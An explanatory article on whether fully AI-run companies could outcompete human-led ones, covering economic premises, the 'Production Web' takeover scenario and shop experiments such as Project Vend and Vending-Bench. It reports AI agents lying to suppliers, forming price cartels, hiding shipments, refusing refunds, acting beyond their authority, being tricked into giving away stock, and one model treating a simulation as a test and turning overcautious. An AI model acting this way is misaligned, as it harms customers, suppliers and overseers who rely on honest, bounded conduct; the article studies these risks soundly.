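# Companies run entirely by AI: whether they would outcompete human-led companies, and what that would do to society

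## What a fully AI-run company is, and the argument that it would win

A fully AI-run company is one in which AI systems do all the work and make all the management decisions, whoever owns it. In 2025 the consultancy BCG called this an "AI-only firm", wrote that no true example yet existed, and advised executives to prepare for one. A year later people were trying to build them. In July 2026 the startup Skyfall AI announced that it wanted to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million and let its AI run much of it (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*).

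Economists, AI researchers and business writers disagree about whether fully AI-run companies could take markets from human-led companies, where people make the management decisions even if they use a lot of AI. They also disagree about how this would affect wages, tax revenue and political power. Some of those who worry most are thinking of a whole economy of AI-run companies. The AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "production web" for a network of automated companies that trade with one another and need no human input. Others write of "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces people in them.

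*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers, looks at whole companies, whereas most discussion of AI and work concerns single jobs, such as whether AI can do what an accountant does. It points out that earlier machines had to operate inside human companies, while AI systems can coordinate with one another and form their own organisations. The paper is a mathematical model, and it presents its results as scenarios, not forecasts. It separates two ways of losing a job that are often confused. In within-firm displacement, a company replaces its own workers with AI, and in the model these jobs disappear gradually. In between-firm displacement, a company loses its market to an AI-run rival, and its workers' jobs can disappear suddenly.

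### Who works, who manages and who owns

A company's owners, called shareholders if it has shares, put up capital and have a claim on the profits. The directors, who sit on its board, appoint and dismiss the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and owe legal duties to the company. Managers decide from day to day what the company makes, whom it hires and what it charges. In a small business, one person may fill all these roles.

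An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as email, code and payments. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition emphasizes that a model directs its own process and tool use. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses a separate term, "agentic AI", for several coordinated agents that divide up a task and work on it over long periods. A company with no people in it would need something like agentic AI in this sense, because an agent that only answers emails can't do all the work of a sales department.

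AI can enter a company in at least five ways, which differ in what they leave for people to do.

| Type of company | Who does the work | Who takes management decisions | Who sits above the managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led company using AI tools | People, with help from AI | People | Human directors and owners |
| AI manager with human staff | People | AI | Human directors and owners |
| AI workforce under human managers | AI | People | Human directors and owners |
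| Only a human board above the AI | AI | AI | Human directors and owners |
| No human owner or director | AI | AI | No person |

Only the last two rows are fully AI-run companies. A company with an AI workforce is still human-led if its managers are people, even if three people manage ten thousand agents. BCG reports that Microsoft uses the term "frontier firm" for roughly this arrangement, in which agents do the core work and people oversee them. A mixed company is one in which people and AI systems share the work or the management, such as a company with an AI manager and human staff. A company with human managers and some AI agents on staff is therefore both mixed and human-led. Under Skyfall's plan, a company would start out mixed, with an AI overseeing pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and human involvement would gradually shrink.

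Most of the economic argument concerns the company whose only humans are its board. BCG expects that for the foreseeable future human founders would set up any AI-only firm, define its mission, sign its documents and carry its legal duties. *AI is the Strategy* (2025), a paper on business models, puts a similar arrangement at the far end of its scale, an autonomous business model in which people keep only high-level strategic oversight and governance. A board can easily move from overseeing to managing without noticing. It is overseeing when it approves the AI's annual plan, but if it starts choosing which products to launch, it is managing, and the company is no longer fully AI-run.

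A company with no human owner or director is the hardest of the five to picture, but legal scholars have written about it for decades. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) traces the discussion to the end of the twentieth century and connects it with decentralised autonomous organisations, which follow rules written into computer programs and can in principle operate without human intervention. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) notes that a company without directors may still have people behind it indirectly, if its shares belong to another company that people manage.

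Whether a company is fully AI-run doesn't depend on how good its AI is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role that the user keeps, and treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. A designer can make a very capable agent stop and ask at every step, or let a mediocre one run unattended on simple tasks. Similarly, a fully AI-run company may perform badly, and a human-led company may use a very capable AI.

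### Two companies that look fully AI-run

XTX Markets is a London trading firm whose algorithms forecast the prices of more than 53,000 financial instruments and trade on the forecasts. "We don't have any human decision making in trading," its co-chief executive Zar Amrolia said in an interview published by Markets Media in about 2016. He added that analysts monitored whether the algorithms were working as designed. The firm had 74 employees then. It now reports 300 employees and $250 billion in daily trading volume. FX News Group's *XTX Markets sees Revenue rise 44% in banner 2025 topping £3.9 billion* put net profit for the year at £1.7 billion. Revenue was about £13 million per employee.

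By the definition above, XTX is a human-led company. Algorithms make the trades, but people do the research behind the forecasts, write the software and run the business, which includes building a data centre in Finland. Its staff roughly quadrupled in the years after it took people out of trading decisions. A company can therefore completely automate its core activity, in this case trading, and still employ many people, though this doesn't rule out AI doing the researchers' jobs too.

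Polsia sells an AI "co-founder" which, it says, can build and run a business autonomously. Its own founder, Ben Broca, is its only employee. The journalist Garfinkle (2026), in *The one-person unicorn*, reported Broca's claim of a $4.5 million revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year), along with some scepticism about such figures from AI startups in general. By July, Polsia had 10,000 paying customers, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (2026), a Chinese report relaying the Wall Street Journal. Broca made the decisions, and enjoyed making them alone, while AI tools handled his email, helped to write and debug the code, answered customers, signed up new ones and dealt with refunds.

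So Polsia is human-led too. The software commentator Viktor Farcic says it is cheating to call a founder with many agents a zero-human company, because it is a one-human company. In DevOps Paradox's *Zero-Human Companies Still Need Humans* (2026), he also estimates that one person can review perhaps five pieces of AI work in an evening, so reviewing a hundred a day would take nineteen more people. As long as people have to check the output, the number of reviewers limits how much the company can produce.

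It is also unclear whose work should count at Polsia. Broca uses an outside law firm and an outside infrastructure company, and calls the arrangement a virtual team. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Organizations Will Produce in an Autonomous Future* listed BottleKeeper, which makes steel containers and has no employees, among its examples of autonomous companies, and then discussed moving the remaining labour outside the company. Having no employees is therefore weak evidence that a company is fully AI-run. But counting every supplier's staff would be too strict, because every company relies on suppliers that employ people, such as electricity utilities. A reasonable test is to count the people whose work the company itself directs, whatever contract they are on. Some of Broca's virtual team would probably count under that test.

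The closest example here of a fully AI-run company may be one owned by a Polsia customer. If the software does everything its maker claims, the customer can supply an idea, let the software build the product, run the advertising and answer complaints, and only read the report it emails each night. The customer's role is then something like that of a one-person board.

### Four ideas from economics and AI research

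The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. A chief executive may prefer a larger company to a more profitable one, and shareholders, who see only the accounts, may not find out. Pay schemes and contracts help, but no contract covers every situation.

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it works for want. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, the economists Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare it with an incomplete contract. A designer trains an AI system by specifying what to reward, and the specification leaves gaps, as a contract does. The resulting system is clearly optimising something, but nobody can be sure what. For example, they quote an instruction for an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform, which doesn't mention whether fake reviews are allowed.

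An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The most important one here is the demand externality, the sales that other companies lose when one company lays off workers. Suppose a company replaces a hundred workers with AI and saves $5 million a year. If those workers then spend $3 million less, nearly all of the lost sales would have gone to other businesses, such as supermarkets, landlords and garages. The company keeps the saving and bears almost none of the loss, so it has little reason to hold back, even if every company would be worse off once all of them had done the same.

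The labour share is the percentage of national income paid to workers. A fully AI-run company pays no wages, so whenever it takes a market from a company with employees, the labour share falls unless pay rises elsewhere.

### The argument in seven premises

BCG's article opens with a scenario in which an insurance executive wakes to the news that a rival with no employees has launched, offering premiums 50% lower and settling claims in minutes. Within hours, the executive's company loses much of its stock market value.

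1. AI can do every job in a company, including management. The word "every" matters, since one task that only a person can do leaves a mixed company. Hadfield and Koh note that OpenAI's five-stage scale of AI progress ends with systems able to function as entire organisations.
2. A company run by AI is cheaper, faster or better than one with people in it. Cheaper may be enough. The economist Ben Shiller told the journalist Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ideal number of human employees inside of any company is zero*, that AI work costs so much less that it doesn't matter if it is a little worse.
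3. Markets move customers and capital to it. Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* includes a version of this claim, that competition will select such companies at unprecedented speed.
4. Law and governments let it operate, at least in places large enough to matter.
5. Its owners' control over it weakens. They still hold the shares, but they understand less and less of what the company does and can correct less of it.
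6. Wages, demand and public revenue fall. Daniel Miessler, the security specialist whose slogan gave Lichtenberg's article its title, estimates that knowledge workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. That is the sum at stake if companies stop paying them. Alex Imas, of *Organizing Intelligence*, replied in the same article that people without work have no money to buy what the companies make.
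7. Political institutions fail to correct this, whether by taxing the companies, sharing out the proceeds or restraining them.

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it first appears, because a human-led company can buy the same AI as its rival. The comparison is therefore between a company with AI alone and one with the same AI plus people wherever people still help. The premise holds only if removing the last people would itself improve the company, because they cost more than they add, slow the rest of the company down or make its decisions worse.

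Two conclusions depend on these premises. The economic one is that fully AI-run companies would take most markets from human-led ones and that people would lose income as a result. It needs premises 1 to 4 for the claim about markets and premise 6 for the claim about income. It does not need premise 5, because owners could stay in complete control and grow very rich while everyone else's wages fell. It does not need premise 7 either, because wages can fall even if the government then makes up the difference.

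The catastrophic conclusion, that societies permanently lose control of their economies, is the only one that depends on premises 5 and 7, and it requires both. If owners lose control of a company but governments don't, regulators can still close it or break it up. If governments lose control but owners keep it, a small group of people ends up with enormous power, which might be terrible but would still leave people in charge. Falling incomes aren't strictly necessary for the catastrophe, but they make it more likely, because people who have no jobs and pay little tax have less bargaining power.

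The argument can also break at a single point and leave something standing.

| If this premise fails | What can still happen |
|---|---|
| 1. AI can do every job | Mixed companies win, and people lose work mainly inside their own companies |
| 2. AI-run companies are better | They exist, but have no edge over mixed companies with the same AI |
| 3. Markets move to them | They do well in some industries, while elsewhere customers stay with companies they trust |
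| 4. Law lets them operate | People keep the posts that the law reserves for them, or the companies grow only in permissive countries |
| 5. Owners lose control | AI-run companies win, and wealth concentrates in human hands |
| 6. Incomes fall | AI-run companies win, and people find other work at decent pay |
| 7. Politics fails to respond | Wages fall, and governments replace the income or rein the companies in |

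Some of these milder outcomes would still be harsh for the people affected. If premise 1 fails only for the last 5% of jobs, existing companies could still cut the other 95%, and wages and tax revenue could fall even if no company were run entirely by AI. A fully AI-run company would add pressure on employers who would rather not cut jobs. A manager can keep the staff while rivals do the same, but not for long once a competitor that pays no wages has taken the customers.

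With this many premises, moderate doubt about each one adds up. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance that all seven are true would be 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21%. For the five that the economic conclusion needs, it would be about 33%. The 80% is only illustrative, and the real chances depend heavily on how the premises are related. AI that can manage a company is probably also cheap to run, so the first two premises tend to be true or false together. In other cases, one premise being true could make another less likely. BCG expects that fear of job losses could bring boycotts and political opposition, so the early success of AI-run companies might lead governments to withdraw the permission that premise 4 requires.

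## The scenario step by step: from automated managers to an economy without people

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, described an early version of the scenario in *Ascended Economy?* (2016). He starts with an ordinary company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice.

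The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change makes it more profitable. Next, an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. In what Alexander calls an "ascended economy", the same thing has happened everywhere. Mines, roads and factories keep multiplying, so the economy still appears to be growing, but no person benefits.

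Alexander doubted this could happen except by accident. He imagined a company that sells mining robots in exchange for steel, and another that sells steel in exchange for mining robots. Once running, the two could supply each other forever, even if no one else wanted either product. But someone would have to set them up. The first companies must sell to people, because there are no other customers, and later companies sell to those companies, so every chain of customers should end with a person. He thought every chain of investors should too. The accident he worried about most was gradual drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and a consumer, and each serves the next slightly badly, the mine may end up doing something no consumer wants.

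He also expected a superintelligent AI to emerge from a laboratory long before anyone could build an economy around AI-run companies. "I don't think the future will be like this," he wrote. A commenter called Graeme added that even if AI made almost everyone's work obsolete, a few million people who owned the first AI systems would be extremely rich and still buy things. Such an economy would have a purpose, though not one that helped everyone else.

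### The Production Web, stage by stage

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) reaches a similar ending without an accident. In its story "The Production Web", ordinary competition between companies pushes people out.

The scenario begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Technology companies turn it into "management assistants", which analyze a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers soon find that the software can direct their staff without them, and can even settle conflicts between employees. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives. Companies that don't use it heavily fall behind, so every company is under pressure to automate.

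The most automated companies can negotiate faster and handle more deals at once, so they begin to trade with one another. They include suppliers of materials, property, construction and utilities, as well as manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can keep operating without buying anything from outside the group.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) retells the story with more detail on this stage. A steelmaker's purchasing software requests prices from hundreds of suppliers. Automated suppliers answer in seconds, while the others need hours or days for their sales staff to check stock and consult managers. Delays cost money, so within months the steelmaker buys only from automated suppliers. In this version, companies keep some people for physical work, and the software sends instructions to their phones, such as which boxes to move to which loading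 dock. These are mixed companies until robots replace those workers.

In Critch's version, one of the companies develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the web have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Everyone else enjoys plentiful cheap goods. The companies now trade so fast that human-run banks slow them down, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors can no longer trace the money.

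The companies still have human directors, but the directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Each company appears to be maximising production in its industry, but its real objective lies in a huge set of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret, tuned in the early days of the software. The courts don't help either, because American competition law mostly covers harm to consumers, such as higher prices, and these companies' prices are very low.

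By the time people agree that the companies are working against humanity's long-term survival, nobody can shut the facilities down, because they are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep people happy, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

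Critch later revised the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023). In this version, the companies learn their objectives by imitating human business leaders, and pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status. The ending is also less final. People might still organise a shutdown, which would bring decades of economic hardship and possibly famine, or they might fight the companies, or die out before they act. Critch and Russell explain why a shutdown would do so much harm by comparing people to ants that feed on acacia trees. Some of these ant species lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees.

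### What changes when the order of events changes

The 2021 post contains four versions of the story. In version 1a, described above, management is automated first. Version 1b starts with engineering. Programmers use coding assistants to automate most of their own jobs, and companies then use the assistants to build negotiating software. One company later develops software that can manage, and the rest of the story is the same.

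In version 1c, banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate and keep pace with the companies' payments, so the companies have less need for a currency of their own. Governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to relax theirs or fall behind. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

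Version 1d takes little more than a year. A company releases free bargaining software, and developers use it to create decentralised autonomous organisations, run by computer programs. Within five months, these organisations have deals with almost every major company. They win over the public by giving away houses, and they give free cars and yachts to homeowners who might push for regulation. In the second year, they build factories that each produce five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days if none ran out of materials.

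Critch compares 1a, 1b and 1c to show that the ending does not depend on who does what first. He calls such a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic", where an agent can be a person, a company or an AI system. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look at something, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the person at the front may change several times without changing where the group ends up.

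In the Production Web, competition keeps the companies as a group moving in the same direction even if one of them changes. Suppose a regulator closes the most ruthless automated steelmaker, or its engineers make it protect people's welfare even when that reduces sales. Builders still want cheap steel quickly, so another steelmaker takes the orders. Critch therefore infers that fixing one company or one AI system would not stop the process. He thinks changing the whole system might even be easier, just as it can be easier to persuade a group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one member to leave the group. He favors reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and making individual AI systems safer, and considers both arguably necessary.

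However, the comparison supports a narrower conclusion. Critch changes the order in which jobs disappear and the way banks respond, but every version has the same intense competition, so it is not surprising that they all end in the same place. A harder test would be a version in which customers stay with slower companies they trust, or in which the largest economies agree on limits and enforce them. One reviewer, who otherwise admired Critch's post, objected that it assumes a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. In reality, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers can object. Another reader sided with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and thought the post distracted from the main danger, which was what individual AI systems would be trying to do.

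In Critch's 2021 scenario, people fail to stop the process because they notice too late and can't coordinate. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he gave a different reason, which is that some people would knowingly accept it. He expected 1–10% of humanity to tolerate an economy that no longer needs people, and to gain power from it until AI replaced them too. He based this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he estimated that 1–10% of AI developers were comfortable with human extinction. AI developers are an unusual group, so this is weak evidence about everyone else.

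He put the chance of extinction by this gradual route at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people would lose control of one of the first AI systems with general human-level abilities. That left 15% for survival. He placed most of the gradual risk between 2030 and 2040, and in that scenario the last people would die between 2040 and 2050. A reader replied that people who strongly oppose extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, the difficulty would be agreeing in time on what was happening and how to respond, and AI could help with both.

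### A milder history, written as if from 2041

Owen Cotton-Barratt imagined a much less dramatic transition in *A brief history of the automated corporation* (2024), published in his newsletter, *Strange Cities*. The piece looks back from 2041 on the rise of companies run by AI and ends with a note that it is not a prediction.

| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Mid to late 2020s | Workers consult AI every day, and managers reorganise tasks so that software can do them |
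| Early to mid 2030s | Companies use AI to decide what to automate next |
| 2032 | The first companies without human workers appear, mostly as gimmicks |
| Mid to late 2030s | Many slow adopters go out of business because they can't compete on price |
| After 2036 | Following scandals, the US and the EU make suppliers of AI services liable if those services help a company break the law |
| Late 2030s | Cheap general-purpose robots take over much of the remaining physical work |
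| 2041 | AI essentially runs most new companies |

Companies replace people in a different order than in version 1a. Critch's companies replace their managers and then, within a few years, everyone else. Cotton-Barratt's companies also replace their managers early, but many keep human staff for physical work until robots arrive, and nearly all keep human boards. Even in 2041, only two small countries allow a board with no people on it. Elsewhere, human directors stay but increasingly let AI do the work. Only a tiny fraction of companies have no human control even in theory.

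Governments also do much better than in the Production Web. They break up the largest conglomerates more readily than in the past, because an automated company loses less efficiency when it is split. Estonia experiments with automated regulators. On average, AI-run companies cause less harm that leads to lawsuits than the human-led companies they replaced. But small suppliers sell less scrupulous AI to companies that want it, and go bankrupt when a client is caught. Regulators in most countries adopt new technology more slowly than the companies they oversee, partly because of highly organised lobbying.

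By late 2026, some of these events were happening earlier than in the scenario. The scenario's companies of 2032 have no human workers, but their boards play a role "somewhat like that of management", which would make them human-led. Polsia, with one founder and no other staff, already came close to that in 2026. Skyfall wants to go further and have its AI make the long-term decisions that executives normally make. "Gimmick" may still be a fair description of Skyfall, because its founders first tested their AI on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a computer game about running a theme park, as Gil reported.

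The technology is also developing differently from Cotton-Barratt's scenario, in which companies automate one workflow after another with specialised systems that run briefly. His narrator says that earlier generations were wrong to expect AI systems that act like people. Skyfall and Polsia are trying to build AI agents that can run a whole business. If that works, a founder could start with an AI-run company instead of spending years reorganising an existing one.

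Legal change has also begun earlier than in the story, though it has not gone as far as some headlines suggested. In May 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, sent the Senate a bill to create a type of company for businesses operated by AI (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). The bill still requires a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, 2026). It had not become law by late September, when experts called it an unprecedented leap into the void (ABC Color, *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"*, 2026). Argentina is much larger than the two small pioneers that Cotton-Barratt had in mind.

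We can't infer much about the later dates from these early signs. A startup can launch an AI-run business in weeks, but driving established companies out of a market or filling warehouses with cheap robots takes far more money and time.

### Steps that the stories assert without argument

Some steps in the Production Web come with a reason. Automated companies might well prefer partners that answer in seconds, and a country that relaxes its rules might well attract business from stricter ones. Several other steps have no explanation.

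One step in the scenario is the removal of the last people from companies. Critch and Russell write that companies that insist on keeping human workers quickly fall behind because they can't match their competitors' prices. That makes sense if people are doing work that software could do for less, but it doesn't explain why a company would lose its market by keeping a few directors. The steelmaker example has the same gap, because a human-led supplier can install software that quotes prices in seconds and leave its managers in charge of everything else.

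The scenario also assumes rapid change. Almost every company automates or closes, apparently within a few years, and the scenario doesn't discuss long contracts, loyal customers, patents or local monopolies that might protect a slower company. In Cotton-Barratt's story, slow adopters also fail because they can't match their competitors' prices, but this happens over the mid and late 2030s. Neither story estimates how large the price difference would be.

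The step from trading without people to no longer needing them is even less clear. Critch's list of industries makes it plausible that a group of automated companies could supply everything it needs. But Alexander's objection still applies: someone owns the shares, and an owner who receives steel and mining robots instead of money has a reason to complain. For the companies to stop serving people altogether, their owners must have lost control of them, be content with what the companies are doing, or be AI systems themselves. The original story suggests the first when it describes objectives that nobody can interpret, but it doesn't explain why the directors kept using software they didn't understand, or why they couldn't replace it while it still depended on human suppliers and banks.

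The last assumption, about how governments respond, accounts for much of the difference between the two futures. In the Production Web, regulators lose track of the companies or compete to attract them, while in Cotton-Barratt's history governments pass liability laws and break up monopolies. Critch and Russell lend some support to the pessimistic version with the example of the oil industry, which people built and now find very difficult to regulate. But they also describe how the US Food and Drug Administration protects people from small amounts of lead in food, which no individual shopper could detect. The organisational scholar Jerry Davis argues in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026) that governments already have the tools to prevent companies with no employees from taking over, if they choose to use them.

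## What businesses run by AI have achieved so far

Whether governments will need those tools depends first on premise 1, that AI can do every job in a company, including management. Since early 2025, researchers have tested this on very small businesses, some simulated and some real.

Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, took part in most of the tests. It puts AI agents in charge of shops to see how they behave, and cares more about finding problems than making money. Its results are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how much an AI-run company could earn.

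| Real business | AI model | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office shop in San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Spring 2025 | Lost money |
| The same shop, expanded to three cities | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Later in 2025 | Few loss-making weeks |
| Andon Market, San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | From April 2026 | Sales, but no profit by August |
| Café in Stockholm | Google Gemini | From April 2026 | Still no profit in November |

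### A refrigerator in Anthropic's office

The office shop belonged to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet where customers paid. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, in which an agent called Claudius ran the shop for about a month. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and talked with customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It could also search the web and keep notes. It was instructed to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. People from Andon Labs restocked the refrigerator and also acted as the wholesaler, which Claudius was not told.

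Claudius lost money through mistakes that most shopkeepers would avoid. One employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought many cubes and priced them below what it had paid. Another customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online for all six. Claudius said it would keep the request in mind. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it resumed within days.

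It also made things up. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. At the end of March it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

Claudius was good at some of the work, such as finding suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk and refusing orders for sensitive items. Anthropic wrote that it would not hire Claudius but thought better instructions, better tools and smarter models could fix most of the problems.

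Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (December 2025) describes a second phase in which the shop did much better. It opened in New York and London and rarely lost money over a week. Claudius now had software to track customers and orders, could always see what it had paid for an item, and could collect the money before placing an order. Anthropic also made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic.

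Two more agents joined the business. One, Clothius, designed T-shirts, hats and stress balls, and many of its products made a decent profit. The other, Seymour Cash, was the chief executive. It set sales targets for Claudius, which needed its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. When Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Some nights Cash and Claudius sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning.

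Anthropic suspects the shop may have become profitable despite its chief executive. Cash and Claudius used the same underlying model, so they shared many blind spots. A company run entirely by AI would have the same problem wherever one AI checks another's work, unless the checker is different enough to notice what the first missed.

Nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from better models. Anthropic also changed the instructions, tools, procedures and number of agents, often at overlapping times, and there was no unchanged shop for comparison. Employees grew tired of pestering Claudius for discounts, and Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made it easier to sell tungsten cubes at a profit. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most useful changes. If that's right, some of the gain came from ordinary office procedure, which might have helped the older model too.

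People still delivered the goods and filled the shelves. They also made the final decision on purchases, because Anthropic gave Claudius no way to pay for anything. Employees had to stop some of its plans. Claudius and Cash were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large delivery of onions the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. After someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It had no authority to hire anyone.

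Anthropic then lent the system to Wall Street Journal reporters, who set out to break it. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), they talked it into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. Most shops don't have this many customers trying to trick them, but even a few could be expensive for an online business, because it is open to everyone and a trick that works once can spread quickly.

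### A simulated year of selling drinks and snacks

In a simulation, researchers can change the model and leave everything else the same. Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simulated vending machine in *Vending-Bench*. The agents had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. The models could do each of these easy tasks on its own, but they often failed to keep doing them sensibly over a run of more than 20 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

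Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version of Vending-Bench. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to grow its bank balance as much as possible. It finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email and moves the goods from storage to the vending machine. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver something other than what they promised or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

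The scores below are from late September 2026, when the lab published Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average bank balance after a simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
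| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |
| Grok 4.3 | xAI | $35 |

These figures are averages over several runs, and small gaps between models mean little. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5, for example, is about $2,100 either way.

The top models now run a profitable business for a whole simulated year, but their results are still far from the best possible. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. That is about four times GPT-6 Astra's balance. However, no person achieved that score in a test, and an average shopkeeper might do much worse.

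The best score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, models would need almost five more years to reach $63,000. A straight line fits past scores well, but progress may not stay linear. One good idea, such as a better way of finding cheap suppliers, could close most of the gap at once.

Running the models is cheap compared with what they earn in the simulation. A simulated year costs about $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Hiring a person to look after a vending machine for a year would cost more than either, though a person would also do physical work such as carrying boxes.

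A newer model doesn't always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5, and Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, came only twelfth, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. Fable 5.2 identified the simulation as a test and recalled the paper about the benchmark, including how the simulation calculates demand. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customer complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

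Fable 5.2 was partly right, since the public description of the test does warn about dishonest suppliers and refund demands. Its score may therefore underestimate how well it would run a real business. But a real shop also has suppliers that go bankrupt and customers who complain. If Fable 5.2 mistook those for a test, it might be just as overcautious there.

Andon Labs also runs an Arena, in which several agents have machines at the same location and can email one another. GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 played against each other in September, and all three earned less than they had when playing alone. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games but ended with an average of $10,530, about $3,900 below its solo score.

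Some models try to avoid competition by fixing prices. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The cartels weren't always stable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it.

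Lying to suppliers is more common. The lab counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told another supplier that it paid $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments in its notes, and it refused most customer refunds.

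The highest scorer, GPT-6 Astra, never lied, so a model doesn't need to cheat to do well. Cheating may also earn more in the simulation than it would elsewhere, since a real supplier might ask to see an invoice, warn other suppliers or go to court. Opus 5 invented rival bids while setting what was then the record score, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) also cautions that a simulation can't prove the model would do this in a live business.

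### A shop and a café with human staff

Andon Labs gave its next agents much more money and control. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to open a store and make a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna designed the brand, chose books, candles and games to sell, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna manages the shop by phone and email and watches it through security cameras. People do the physical work, so the shop, Andon Market, is a mixed company with an AI manager.

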